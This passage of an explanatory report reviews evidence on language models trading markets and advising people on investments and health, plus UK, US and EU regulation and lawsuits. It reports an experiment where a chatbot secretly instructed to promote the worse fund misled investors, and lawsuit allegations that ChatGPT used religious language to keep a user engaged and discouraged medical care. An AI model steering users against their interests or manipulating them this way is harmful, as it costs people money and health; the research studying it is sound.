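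Li, Kim and colleagues did not remove look-ahead bias, and argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the agents failed even though they may have remembered some of the past prices. Models can remember past prices well, but recall is best for famous companies and recent years. Gao and colleagues found that their model recalled almost nothing on about 42% of the company-days they tested. An agent can therefore rely less on memory in a test of random shares over 20 years than in a six-month test of Tesla. Li, Kim and colleagues' results apply to two agents built on models that are now old, and do not show that a newer agent would fail.

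### Live contests

The company Nof1 gave six general models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies in a contest called Alpha Arena. All six received the same prompts, and the contest ended on 3 November 2025 after just over a fortnight. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | 22% |
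| DeepSeek | $10,489 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300, a loss of 30%, and four of them did worse than holding cash.

The contest ran each model once, for about 16 days, which was too little to show which model was the better trader. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from so short a period is almost 5. The size of the losses is more informative, because a trader can lose half an account in two weeks only by taking very large risks. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, also acknowledged in Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* that language models do not handle series of numbers very well. The contest gave them nothing else. Lopez-Lira and Tang had used news, which suits a language model better.

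A second round ended on 3 December 2025, and most models lost money again. The winner, Grok 4.20, made 12.11% in two weeks according to one article by AIgazine, while another gives its final balance as $14,673, a gain of 47%. The 47% figure may describe only the best of several accounts, because the models had $320,000 in total, or 32 accounts of $10,000. If 32 independent accounts were traded without skill, the best should finish about two standard deviations above the average.

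Rankings also change between markets. In a live currency-trading test by the business school at the University of Hong Kong (HKU), Qwen again came first, gaining 9.9%, but DeepSeek, second in Alpha Arena, came last, losing 15.1%. Models that traded more often or took more risk did not reliably earn more. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran agents for 50 days in shares and in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Success in one did not carry over to the other, and a high rating on the general benchmark LMArena did not predict good trading. Fifty days are too few to rank traders reliably, so some of this inconsistency is probably luck.

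*StockBench* (2025) is a backtest over four months of recent prices, chosen so that the models could not have seen them in training. Its agents trade large US shares once a day and pay no trading costs, which makes the task easier than real investing. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a live test, Agent Market Arena, which had run for only two months when the paper appeared but has no fixed end date. An open-ended test will eventually reduce the role of luck, provided its organisers keep the same agents running, including those that perform badly.

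### When many investors use the same model

A profitable forecast stops making money once many investors act on it. In the theory that accompanies Lopez-Lira and Tang's results, these investors' trades make prices more accurate, which benefits the market but removes the strategy's profit.

The same process spreads mistakes when the model is wrong. Suppose 100 equally large investors each misjudge a company's value by about 10%, independently of one another. Their errors mostly cancel, so the average of their estimates is off by about 1%. If all 100 rely on the same model and its estimate is off by 10%, the average is off by 10% too. They may also try to sell at the same moment when the model's estimate falls.

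The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities in the major economies, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same models and data could make markets move more closely together. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that firms using similar AI systems might take similar positions and amplify a shock.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by the US Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, tested whether language models herd when they trade. It repeated a classic experiment in which each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. Traders herd when they ignore the hint and follow the crowd. The models herded less than people had and relied more on their own information. But guiding them to maximise profit could lead them to herd when following others was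 profitable.

This experiment does not settle the regulators' concern, because investors can act alike without copying each other. Two funds that send the same headline to the same model will usually get the same answer. There is some reassurance in how different models behaved in Alpha Arena. Given the same data and prompts, Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often bet on falling prices while Claude rarely did, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. The danger therefore depends on how many investors share a model and how closely they follow it. In the South Korean pension experiment described earlier, employees moved only part of the way towards the AI's portfolio, which would weaken the effect but not remove it.

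## Investors asking for advice: field data and experiments

Many private investors now ask a chatbot what to do with their savings. In a 2026 survey of 836 UK investors by the polling company Opinium, 54% had used AI to look up investment information and 43% said they would use it to decide where to invest, according to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026). Such advice can be useful without predicting prices. Many people take needless risks by holding only a few companies' shares, or pay more in fees than they have to, and a chatbot that repeats textbook advice could help with both. But it could also promote products its owner wants to sell.

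### An assistant inside a wealth platform

Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied customers of Mezzi, a US platform where people can link their investment accounts. In November 2024 Mezzi added an assistant that runs on ChatGPT and Gemini and receives details of the customer's portfolio. Baldinger could match about 70,000 pairs of questions and answers to the same customers' trades.

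The assistant favoured index funds, which hold the shares in a market index and usually charge low fees. *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026) reports that customers asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their messages, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of its answers. Gupta supervises Baldinger's doctoral research, so this account of it is not independent.

Baldinger estimated the assistant's effect using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change among investors who start using the assistant with the change over the same months among those who have not started. Simply comparing users with non-users could mislead because the two groups might have invested differently anyway, and comparing users before and after they started would mislead if all investors were moving towards index funds. Suppose that investors who start in March raise the index funds' share of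 their purchases from 33% to 42%, while those who have not started go from 30% to 31.4%. The estimated effect is the first group's 9-point rise minus the second's 1.4-point rise, or 7.6 points. The design is called "staggered" because people start in different months, so researchers repeat the calculation for each starting month and average the results.

The figures in that example are invented, except for the 7.6 percentage points, which is Baldinger's estimate of how much the assistant raised investment in index funds relative to single shares. Index funds previously made up about a third of purchases, so this is an increase of almost a quarter. The increase appeared in the month people started using the assistant and was still there nine months later.

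Baldinger also estimated the effect on return loss, the expected return that investors give up by spreading their money badly. It can be calculated from the Sharpe ratio:

return loss = (Sharpe ratio of a well-spread portfolio × standard deviation of the investor's portfolio) − the investor's expected return above cash.

If a diversified portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, an investor who accepts a standard deviation of 20% can expect to earn 8% above cash. An investor who takes the same risk with a handful of shares and can expect only 6% above cash has a return loss of 2 percentage points.

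Using the assistant reduced return loss by an average of 0.43 percentage points a year, and by 1.01 points for people with the least diversified portfolios. Those reductions are worth $215 and $505 a year on savings of $50,000. These are expected gains, calculated from people's holdings. Actual returns vary too much from year to year for any one investor to notice a difference of this size.

### Who chose to use it

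Mezzi's customers chose whether and when to use the assistant. They had already joined a wealth platform, so they probably paid more attention to their finances than most people and may have been more willing to take advice. The results may not apply to people who would never think of asking for advice.

The timing of people's first use of the assistant could also distort the estimate. Someone who decides to stop betting on single shares might open the assistant and buy an index fund in the same week, and the method would attribute the purchase to the assistant even though the person had already decided to switch. Gupta reports that users' purchases were not already shifting towards index funds before they started, which rules out a gradual change of mind but leaves open a sudden one.

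A change that customers did not choose provides better evidence. In December 2025 Mezzi rewrote the assistant's standing instructions to encourage it to name specific investments, then reversed the change in January. The share of answers that explicitly recommended a purchase rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. The share of purchases that went into funds rose by 8 percentage points, then fell by the same amount.

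A sudden resolution to invest better cannot easily explain why people's purchases rose and fell after the company's edits. However, many Americans sell shares for tax reasons in December or add to their retirement accounts around the new year, which could account for some of the movement. Purchases also rose and fell by the same amount, even though recommendations fell by almost twice as much as they had risen. The episode still makes it likely that the recommendations themselves changed what people bought.

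Baldinger discloses that Mezzi provided the data and that she worked for the company as an unpaid contractor, with no financial interest in it. Researchers often need this kind of arrangement to see private trading records, but it lets the company decide who can study its product. Mezzi also benefits from the findings. Its chief executive, Manish Jain, publicised one of them, that 36% of buy recommendations led to purchases (Prior, 2026, *Mezzi CEO Says AI Wealth Advice Is Driving Real Investment Decisions*). That figure includes any recommendation that a customer acted on within ten trading days. The assistant probably did not cause all of these purchases, because some customers were likely planning to buy before they asked. A similar study on another company's platform would be a useful check.

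### The question shapes the advice

Chatbots can also give less cautious advice than the assistant that preferred index funds. For *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected daily share recommendations from several language models. The models recommended undiversified portfolios of large companies whose shares had recently risen, mostly companies that were getting a lot of media attention. The portfolios did not earn significantly more than comparable shares.

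The two studies' findings are compatible because the models were responding to different requests. When the customer had not mentioned a particular share, about 90% of the Mezzi assistant's buy recommendations were for funds. Someone who asks only which shares to buy will probably get a list of shares, and may never hear that a fund would suit them better.

*The Double-Edged Mind*, a working paper from the SAFE research institute in Frankfurt, reports an experiment with 374 people in which those who could consult a chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay in it. But the paper also links chatbots to confirmation-seeking, which means looking for support for what one already believes.

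Even good advice may be too uniform. Vanguard's VTI, a fund that holds shares across the whole US market, made up 54% of the Mezzi assistant's recommendations. This is much safer than recommending the same company to everyone, since the fund owns shares in thousands of companies. But it leaves investors entirely in US shares. It also gives Vanguard a large advantage over other fund managers, which probably reflects how often people praise its funds online.

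### Steering investors to the worse fund

Mezzi's edits happened to push customers towards investments that most economists would recommend. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested what happens when the instructions work against the customer. Of the 3,700 people in the final sample, 2,300 chose between two funds and 1,400 played banks or financial advisers. Some reports, including Evidence Investor's, wrongly say that all 3,700 chose between the funds.

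In each of six rounds, each investor received 100 units of play money and decided how much to put into an index fund. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final amount, while Provider B charged 6 units per purchase and took 3%.

Because both funds grew at the same rate, the index's performance did not affect which one was better. For someone who put in *x* units each round, the final amounts were in proportion to

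A: (*x* − 2) × 0.91 and B: (*x* − 6) × 0.97.

A is better at 50 units (43.7 to 42.7), and B is better at 100 units (91.2 to 89.2). The two are equal at about 67 units. Each investor therefore had one right answer, whatever their attitude to risk.

Some investors chose a provider without advice. A second group consulted a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to promote a randomly chosen provider. A third group used the same chatbot, but the researchers presented it as a service from the investor's bank and told investors that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. Two more groups exchanged typed messages with a human adviser, who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the provider the adviser had to promote.

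| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Person without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by over 23 points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29 points when it promoted the worse one. The model was able to identify the better fund, naming it 99% of the time when asked neutrally in 1,000 trial runs.

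The effect of the secret instruction is the most reliable result, because the fund the chatbot promoted was chosen at random. Comparisons between the groups are slightly less reliable, since the researchers ran the groups on different days and the participants differed in some ways, though adjusting for these differences changed the results little. The chatbots were clearly more persuasive than untrained advisers. Their lead over people who said they worked as financial advisers was small, and it is uncertain because only 200 investors spoke to one of these advisers.

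Bad advice misled even investors who knew more about finance. Those who put at least 67 units into the fund tended to have higher financial literacy, and 88% of them chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. Among those who invested less, 28% chose correctly without advice, perhaps because they looked only at the percentage fee. This rose to between 74% and 86% when a chatbot promoted the better fund. The investors who chose worst on their own gained the most from honest advice, as the least diversified investors had at Mezzi.

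### What the disclosure left out

Telling investors about the bank's interest made no detectable difference, but the disclosure was vague. Investors learned that the bank could gain from their choice, but not which choice would benefit it. A plain warning that the bank earned more if investors chose provider B might have worked better, but there is reason to doubt this. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment on sponsored products in which explicit labels did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence either. They suggest that firms should instead screen their recommendations and reject any product that pays less than an equivalent one in every outcome, unless something about the client justifies it.

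Small stakes may have made investors less careful. At the index's average growth, the wrong choice cost someone who invested all their money only about 6 pence. A person choosing a pension fund has far more reason to check the advice. But real fees are harder to compare than the two in the experiment, and real investors often overlook fee differences of a fraction of a percentage point, which add up to large sums over 30 years.

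Investors also had little sense that anything was wrong. Those who used the neutral chatbot rated their satisfaction at an average of 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. A company might notice a gap that small by reviewing thousands of conversations, but an investor could not detect it from a single conversation.

In the Oxford trial, by contrast, people often failed to use a chatbot's correct medical suggestions. The investors had an easier task. They chose between two named options and nearly always received a clear recommendation, which is easy to follow whether or not it is honest.

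### The report that chatbots get 57% of questions wrong

Advice can also fail without anyone intending it to. In September 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reported that chatbots failed on 57% of financial questions. The figure comes from "Artificial Authority", a report by Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms. Those firms compete with free chatbots, so Saturn has an interest in showing that chatbots are unreliable.

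Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions, five times each, on subjects such as debt, mortgages, student loans, pensions and inheritance tax. The models included free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The headline figure excludes one model that its developer had retired. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning switched on, failed 39% of the time.

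Saturn reports an average pass rate of 43%, with 54% on the easiest questions and 12% on the hardest, which combined several tax rules with precise figures. An answer passed only if it included every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. Under this marking, a model that included each of ten required points 92% of the time would pass only 43% of the time. Rao and colleagues' all-or-nothing marking of diagnoses lowered scores in the same way.

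The types of error matter more than the total:

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Approximate share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Made up a rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Relied on out-of-date rules | 2.3% | 1.3% |

More than half of the failures were therefore omissions. An omission can be expensive if it leads someone to miss a tax deadline, for example, but most people would not call an incomplete answer wrong. Saturn's results are reasonable evidence that chatbots often leave out something important when a question involves detailed rules, but poor evidence that most of what they say about money is false. Scores for human advisers under the same marking rule would make the 57% much easier to interpret.

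Academic tests of investment advice have had more favourable results. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues asked 32 models to suggest portfolios for 64 invented investors. The portfolios generally suited the investors' circumstances and would have performed about as well in the past as professionally managed ones. That past performance deserves little weight, because look-ahead bias may have inflated it. Fine-tuned models produced portfolios that were harder to put into practice and less responsive to the investor's circumstances, so specialising a model again did not help.

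Fieberg and colleagues found no sign that the models treated men and women differently. But according to Quartz (2026), a study in the *Journal of Financial Planning* tested seven chatbots on emergency savings, retirement withdrawals and portfolios, and found that their recommendations differed by race or gender in some cases. The recommendations were also inconsistent.

### What young British investors believe

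Many users misunderstand how well they are protected. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, surveyed people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it. According to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* (2026), 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, 38% were happy to base an investment decision on it alone, and 32% thought they could get compensation if the advice turned out badly. The regulator says that general chatbots fall outside its rules, though tools built to give financial advice would probably fall within them.

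Ignorance of AI's mistakes is only part of the problem. Of those surveyed, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information and 38% said they would decide on its answer alone, so at least 11% would do so despite knowing it could be wrong. People may be more careful with real money than they said they would be.

Most of those surveyed (86%) also knew they should check the sources an AI cites. Checking sources would expose a made-up tax rule, but it would not expose the steering that Greubel and colleagues tested, because a chatbot can quote both funds' fees correctly and still recommend the worse fund. An investor would do better to work out the total cost of each fund, or to give the same figures to a chatbot whose owner earns nothing from the choice and ask which fund would leave them with more money.

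## Rules and liability: when information becomes regulated advice

Some young British investors assume that AI-generated financial information is regulated. The mistake is understandable, because a chatbot and a licensed adviser can recommend the same fund in the same words. In finance and in medicine, the rules for a product depend mainly on what it does, who uses it and what its maker says it is for, so users of two products that give the same wrong answer can have very different protection.

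### The US test for medical software

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Makers of higher-risk devices generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January to replace a 2022 version, explains how the agency interprets that exemption.

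Software has to meet four conditions to qualify. Two law firms, in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), describe how the agency has revised its reading of them:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes or a treatment guideline.
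3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend them to rely mainly on the software.

The main change in the 2026 guidance concerns software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. The 2022 version required more than one option. According to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, the FDA still considers single-answer software a device, but will not enforce the device rules if the software meets the other three conditions and its recommendation is the only clinically plausible one. Recommending thyroid hormone for a patient whose thyroid has been removed would clearly meet that last requirement, but recommending a single drug for high blood pressure would not, because several are usually reasonable.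 The FDA can also withdraw this policy more easily than Congress can change a law.

Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions Congress never wrote. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance does not mention AI and that the agency issued it without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

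### AI Consult and ChatGPT under that test

AI Consult checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, where the FDA has no authority. If a US clinic built a copy, it would probably meet the first two conditions, since it would read typed notes and individual test results. It might fail the first condition if it also read a continuous feed from a heart monitor. That condition excludes software that analyses patterns, and the FDA may treat continuous readings as a pattern, according to CITI Program, which trains researchers.

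The third condition also mostly favours exemption. CITI Program lists drug-interaction alerts and software that compares a patient's record with guidelines as common examples of exempt support. A reminder to take a child's temperature fits easily. But AI Consult gives one action to consider, and if it named one antibiotic when two were suitable, the FDA's promise on single recommendations would not cover it. The developer could avoid this by having the model list the alternatives.

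The fourth condition is the hardest for a language model to meet. AI Consult gives a reason for each alert, but a model can write a convincing reason for bad advice. A clinician can check the advice properly only if the alert also points to the guideline and the facts in the record that support it. Even a tool that does this can qualify for the exemption and still cause automation bias, because the condition concerns only what the maker intends and what the clinician is able to review. The Pakistani doctors who followed planted errors had the full written cases in front of them and could have rejected the suggestions.

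This exemption doesn't cover consumer chatbots, because their users are not health professionals. To regulate a chatbot as a medical device, however, the FDA would still have to show that its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. ChatGPT Health is less clear, because OpenAI promotes it for health questions and lets users connect their medical records. Regardless of the terms of use, telling someone that their chest pain is a pulled muscle is much closer to diagnosis than explaining a cholesterol result.

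As a result, a developer who openly builds a tool for doctors has to meet four conditions or seek the FDA's permission. Oddly, a company that disclaims any medical purpose may need to do neither, even though its users are less able than doctors to spot a mistake.

### Europe's two sets of rules

The EU's medical device law, which has applied since May 2021, also depends on the maker's intended purpose, but it has no equivalent of the US exemption. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, so an independent certifier has to assess it before sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. A European version of AI Consult would probably need a certificate even if clinicians could check every alert.

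The AI Act adds a second set of duties. It classes AI as high-risk when it is, or is part of, a medical device that needs outside certification. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible, and the oversight rules mention automation bias. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set their start date as 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by a year.

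Some of the Act's lighter duties already apply. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models have had to document them. Since 2 August 2026, developers of chatbots have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. In finance, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice.

### Personal recommendations in Britain

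British financial rules apply to activities, whatever technology a firm uses. A website that explains why index funds usually have low fees provides general information. A firm that tells a customer to move her pension into one of those funds because of her age and savings makes a personal recommendation and needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Authorised firms can also offer "targeted support", in which they make suggestions to groups of customers with similar characteristics.

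The FCA asked one of its own senior officials, Sheldon Mills, to examine how AI might change these services by 2030. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, published on 6 July, describes five stages in which people hand over more and more control:

| The person's role | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the person |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the person decides |
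| Approver | Prepares actions for the person to authorise |
| Observer | Acts within set limits while the person monitors |

Mills concludes that two existing sets of duties on firms work well through the first three stages. The Consumer Duty requires firms to seek good outcomes for their customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives responsible for taking reasonable steps to prevent breaches. These duties are harder to apply in the later stages, because a customer who agreed once to let an agent manage her savings may not understand the thousands of small decisions it then makes.

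The regulatory boundary is strained sooner, at the third stage. A general chatbot can already make recommendations based on a user's own details, which is more than targeted support allows an authorised firm to do. Mills therefore recommended that the FCA review general-purpose models within three to six months, by early January 2027. The FCA would then change its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary, or leave things as they are. In the longer term, Mills wants the FCA to seek new powers.

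### The FCA's answer

The FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, Jessica Rusu, responded on 19 October in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA is including six of the seven recommendations in its current work. Rusu asked the makers of general chatbots for clear and consistent disclaimers on financial answers but set no deadline. The FCA still holds that general chatbots fall outside its remit. It also published examples of good practice, which create no new requirements, and said that firms remain responsible for AI they buy.

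Rusu said the aim was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear (Professional Adviser, *FCA*, 2026). Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not argue for new legislation on AI (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). Her position is hard to reconcile with Mills's long-term proposal for new powers, but it would still allow the FCA to change its guidance.

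The FCA has been more specific about agents that act for a customer. Its November 2026 guidance, *Our approach to Agentic AI*, covers technology companies and social media platforms as well as financial firms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that some products may need authorisation at launch and others only as they develop. The regulator is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange loans or make investments.

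The solicitor Gareth Fatchett (2026) disputes the FCA's view of ordinary chatbots. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, he describes asking several widely available models for specific financial advice, and argues that the FCA's conclusion needs serious scrutiny. His argument is supported by a 2018 change in British law, which made the definition of regulated advice wider for businesses with no FCA permission than for authorised firms. If such a business advises on the merits of buying a particular investment, this can count as regulated advice even if it is not tailored to the customer. A chatbot's developer could reply that its business is providing a general tool, not investment advice. Mills wants the FCA's review to examine how the condition that advice be given "by way of business" applies to such tools.

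### Advisers and brokers in the United States

In the US, a firm's duties depend on its relationship with the customer. An investment adviser owes clients a fiduciary duty, which means giving careful advice and putting the client's interests first. Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker who recommends an investment to a private customer has to act in that customer's best interest when making the recommendation. If a broker's chatbot steered customers to a more expensive fund because that fund paid the broker more, the broker could not defend itself by saying that a model had written the recommendation.

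The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, told firms in June 2024 that its rules apply to language models as they do to any other technology. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned about AI agents that act without a person's approval or go beyond what the user intended. It suggested that firms keep logs of prompts and answers, record which version of a model they used, and have people review the output.

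In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed requiring advisers and brokers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the software they use to guide investors. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, but the older duties still apply. The SEC's examination priorities for its 2026 financial year include whether firms supervise their AI tools and describe them accurately. In 2024 the advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI.

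These duties do not clearly cover a general chatbot. The law on investment advisers applies to people paid to advise on securities, and in 1985 the Supreme Court held that it did not cover a publisher whose newsletters gave every reader the same advice. A chatbot given a user's age, debts and savings is much less like a newsletter, but its developer can argue that subscribers pay for general help, including with recipes and computer code, and not specifically for advice on securities.

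### The lawsuits over medical advice

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court on 22 July 2026. ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the allegations. Winters had recurrent dizzy spells, and the lawsuit says GPT-4o advised him to limit his movement and stay at home. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it allegedly said this was probably not dangerous. He was in hospital the next day with a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs caused by a blood clot. According to the lawsuit, doctors said his lack of movement had probably caused it.

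The suit also alleges that ChatGPT stopped recommending a doctor as the conversations went on, used religious language to keep Winters engaged, and later urged him to skip the rehabilitation his doctors had prescribed. Winters claims this amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). He wants damages and a court order requiring ChatGPT to end a conversation when the user needs immediate medical help. He also asked the court to halt the rollout of ChatGPT Health until outsiders had audited its safety. OpenAI opened the feature to US users the following day.

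OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. He added that blaming chatbots for everything that follows from people's medical decisions "oversimplifies a much bigger challenge". OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

*How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), an article of 1 December, mentions two lawsuits against OpenAI and reports no ruling in either. In May, the parents of a man who died of an overdose sued, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him to take a dangerous combination of substances. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it was working to improve ChatGPT's safety. In October, the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy filed a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI and Altman. They allege that ChatGPT gave her dangerous and inaccurate advice and that she died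 after gradually reducing her medication.

State governments allege more broadly that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that it gave dangerous medical advice. Florida's attorney general sued the company in June and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of "lying to Iowans". OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different age groups and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

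Private claimants have to connect a particular injury to particular answers. Winters would need to show that he would have sought help in time without ChatGPT's advice, and OpenAI can point to its warnings. A second difficulty is whether a chatbot's answer counts as part of a product. In 1991 a US appeals court ruled that a publisher was not liable to two people who became critically ill after relying on its mushroom guide, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court suggested that faulty software might be a product. A chatbot is software that produces text, so both sides can cite the ruling. The states' claims concern what OpenAI told the public, so they may depend less on proving what caused one person's injury.

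### Who pays for a wrong answer today

| Who relied on the answer | Who bears the loss | Main route to compensation |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician | The patient, unless the clinician or hospital was negligent | A malpractice claim |
| A patient using a chatbot | The patient | A lawsuit against the developer |
| An adviser or broker | The client, unless the firm broke its duties | A complaint to the firm, then an ombudsman (UK) or usually arbitration (US) |
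| An investor using a general chatbot | The investor | No financial complaints scheme, and possibly a claim under consumer law |

Clinicians remain responsible for their decisions, so a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug on a model's advice will probably have to explain why a competent doctor would have done the same. Ignoring the model is also risky, because a tool like AI Consult records its warnings, and an injured patient's lawyer could use an ignored red alert as evidence. The hospital might try to recover money from the developer, depending on its contract. Tanatarova reports that a draft bill in Utah would set out when developers, doctors and healthcare organisations are legally responsible for harm caused by AI errors.

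An adviser's client has a better chance of compensation than someone who asked a chatbot, but only if the advice was unsuitable or careless, not just because a sensible fund lost money. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) notes that a licensed adviser owes a duty of care and carries insurance, while neither obligation applies to a general model. Mills thinks consumer law may help some people harmed by a chatbot, but cites the Law Commission's finding that how effective this law is depends on the circumstances.

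New EU product liability rules will give patients another route to compensation. They cover software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, and an injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was negligent. Courts will still have to decide whether a model's wrong answer is a defect. The rules exclude purely financial losses, so they will not help someone who loses money by following a model's investment advice.

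### Whether chatbots should have the same duties

Supporters of the current system argue that it already makes someone responsible wherever a professional is involved, and that rules written for today's models would soon be out of date. When the FCA published the Mills Review, FCA leaders called the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime critical to keeping pace with AI. The supporters' best argument against extending the rules to chatbots is that many people have no professional to ask. Only about 9% of British consumers take traditional financial advice. If every personal answer required authorisation, developers might make their chatbots refuse, leaving many users with no advice at all. The Mezzi study suggests that these users would lose out, since customers there spread their money better after they began using an AI assistant.

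The argument for extending the rules is that existing duties bind clinicians and authorised firms, and someone who asks ChatGPT is dealing with neither. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, a policy adviser at PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers, calls for a level playing field. PIMFA's members would benefit from that, but if a recommendation can do the same damage whoever makes it, the customer needs protection in either case. According to Freshfields (2026), a British parliamentary committee has also warned of "potentially serious harm" to consumers and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026.

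The FCA mainly asks chatbot makers for disclaimers, which are unlikely to be enough. Greubel and colleagues tested a vague disclaimer and found that it did not protect investors. Even a clear one does not help a user who understands it but has nobody else to ask.

Mills points to an option between full authorisation and none. Britain's Designated Activities Regime lets the Treasury regulate a single activity without requiring the company to become an authorised firm. The government could use it to stop chatbots from favouring funds whose providers pay for the recommendation, while still allowing chatbots to explain what an index fund is. This would address the steering that Greubel and colleagues measured, with little effect on people who only want information.

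Medicine could have similarly narrow rules. Winters's proposal to end the conversation in an emergency could leave a frightened person with no guidance. A safer rule would require showing emergency instructions first and testing that they appear reliably. Testing before release could catch failures like the missing crisis banners that Ramaswamy and colleagues found in ChatGPT Health.
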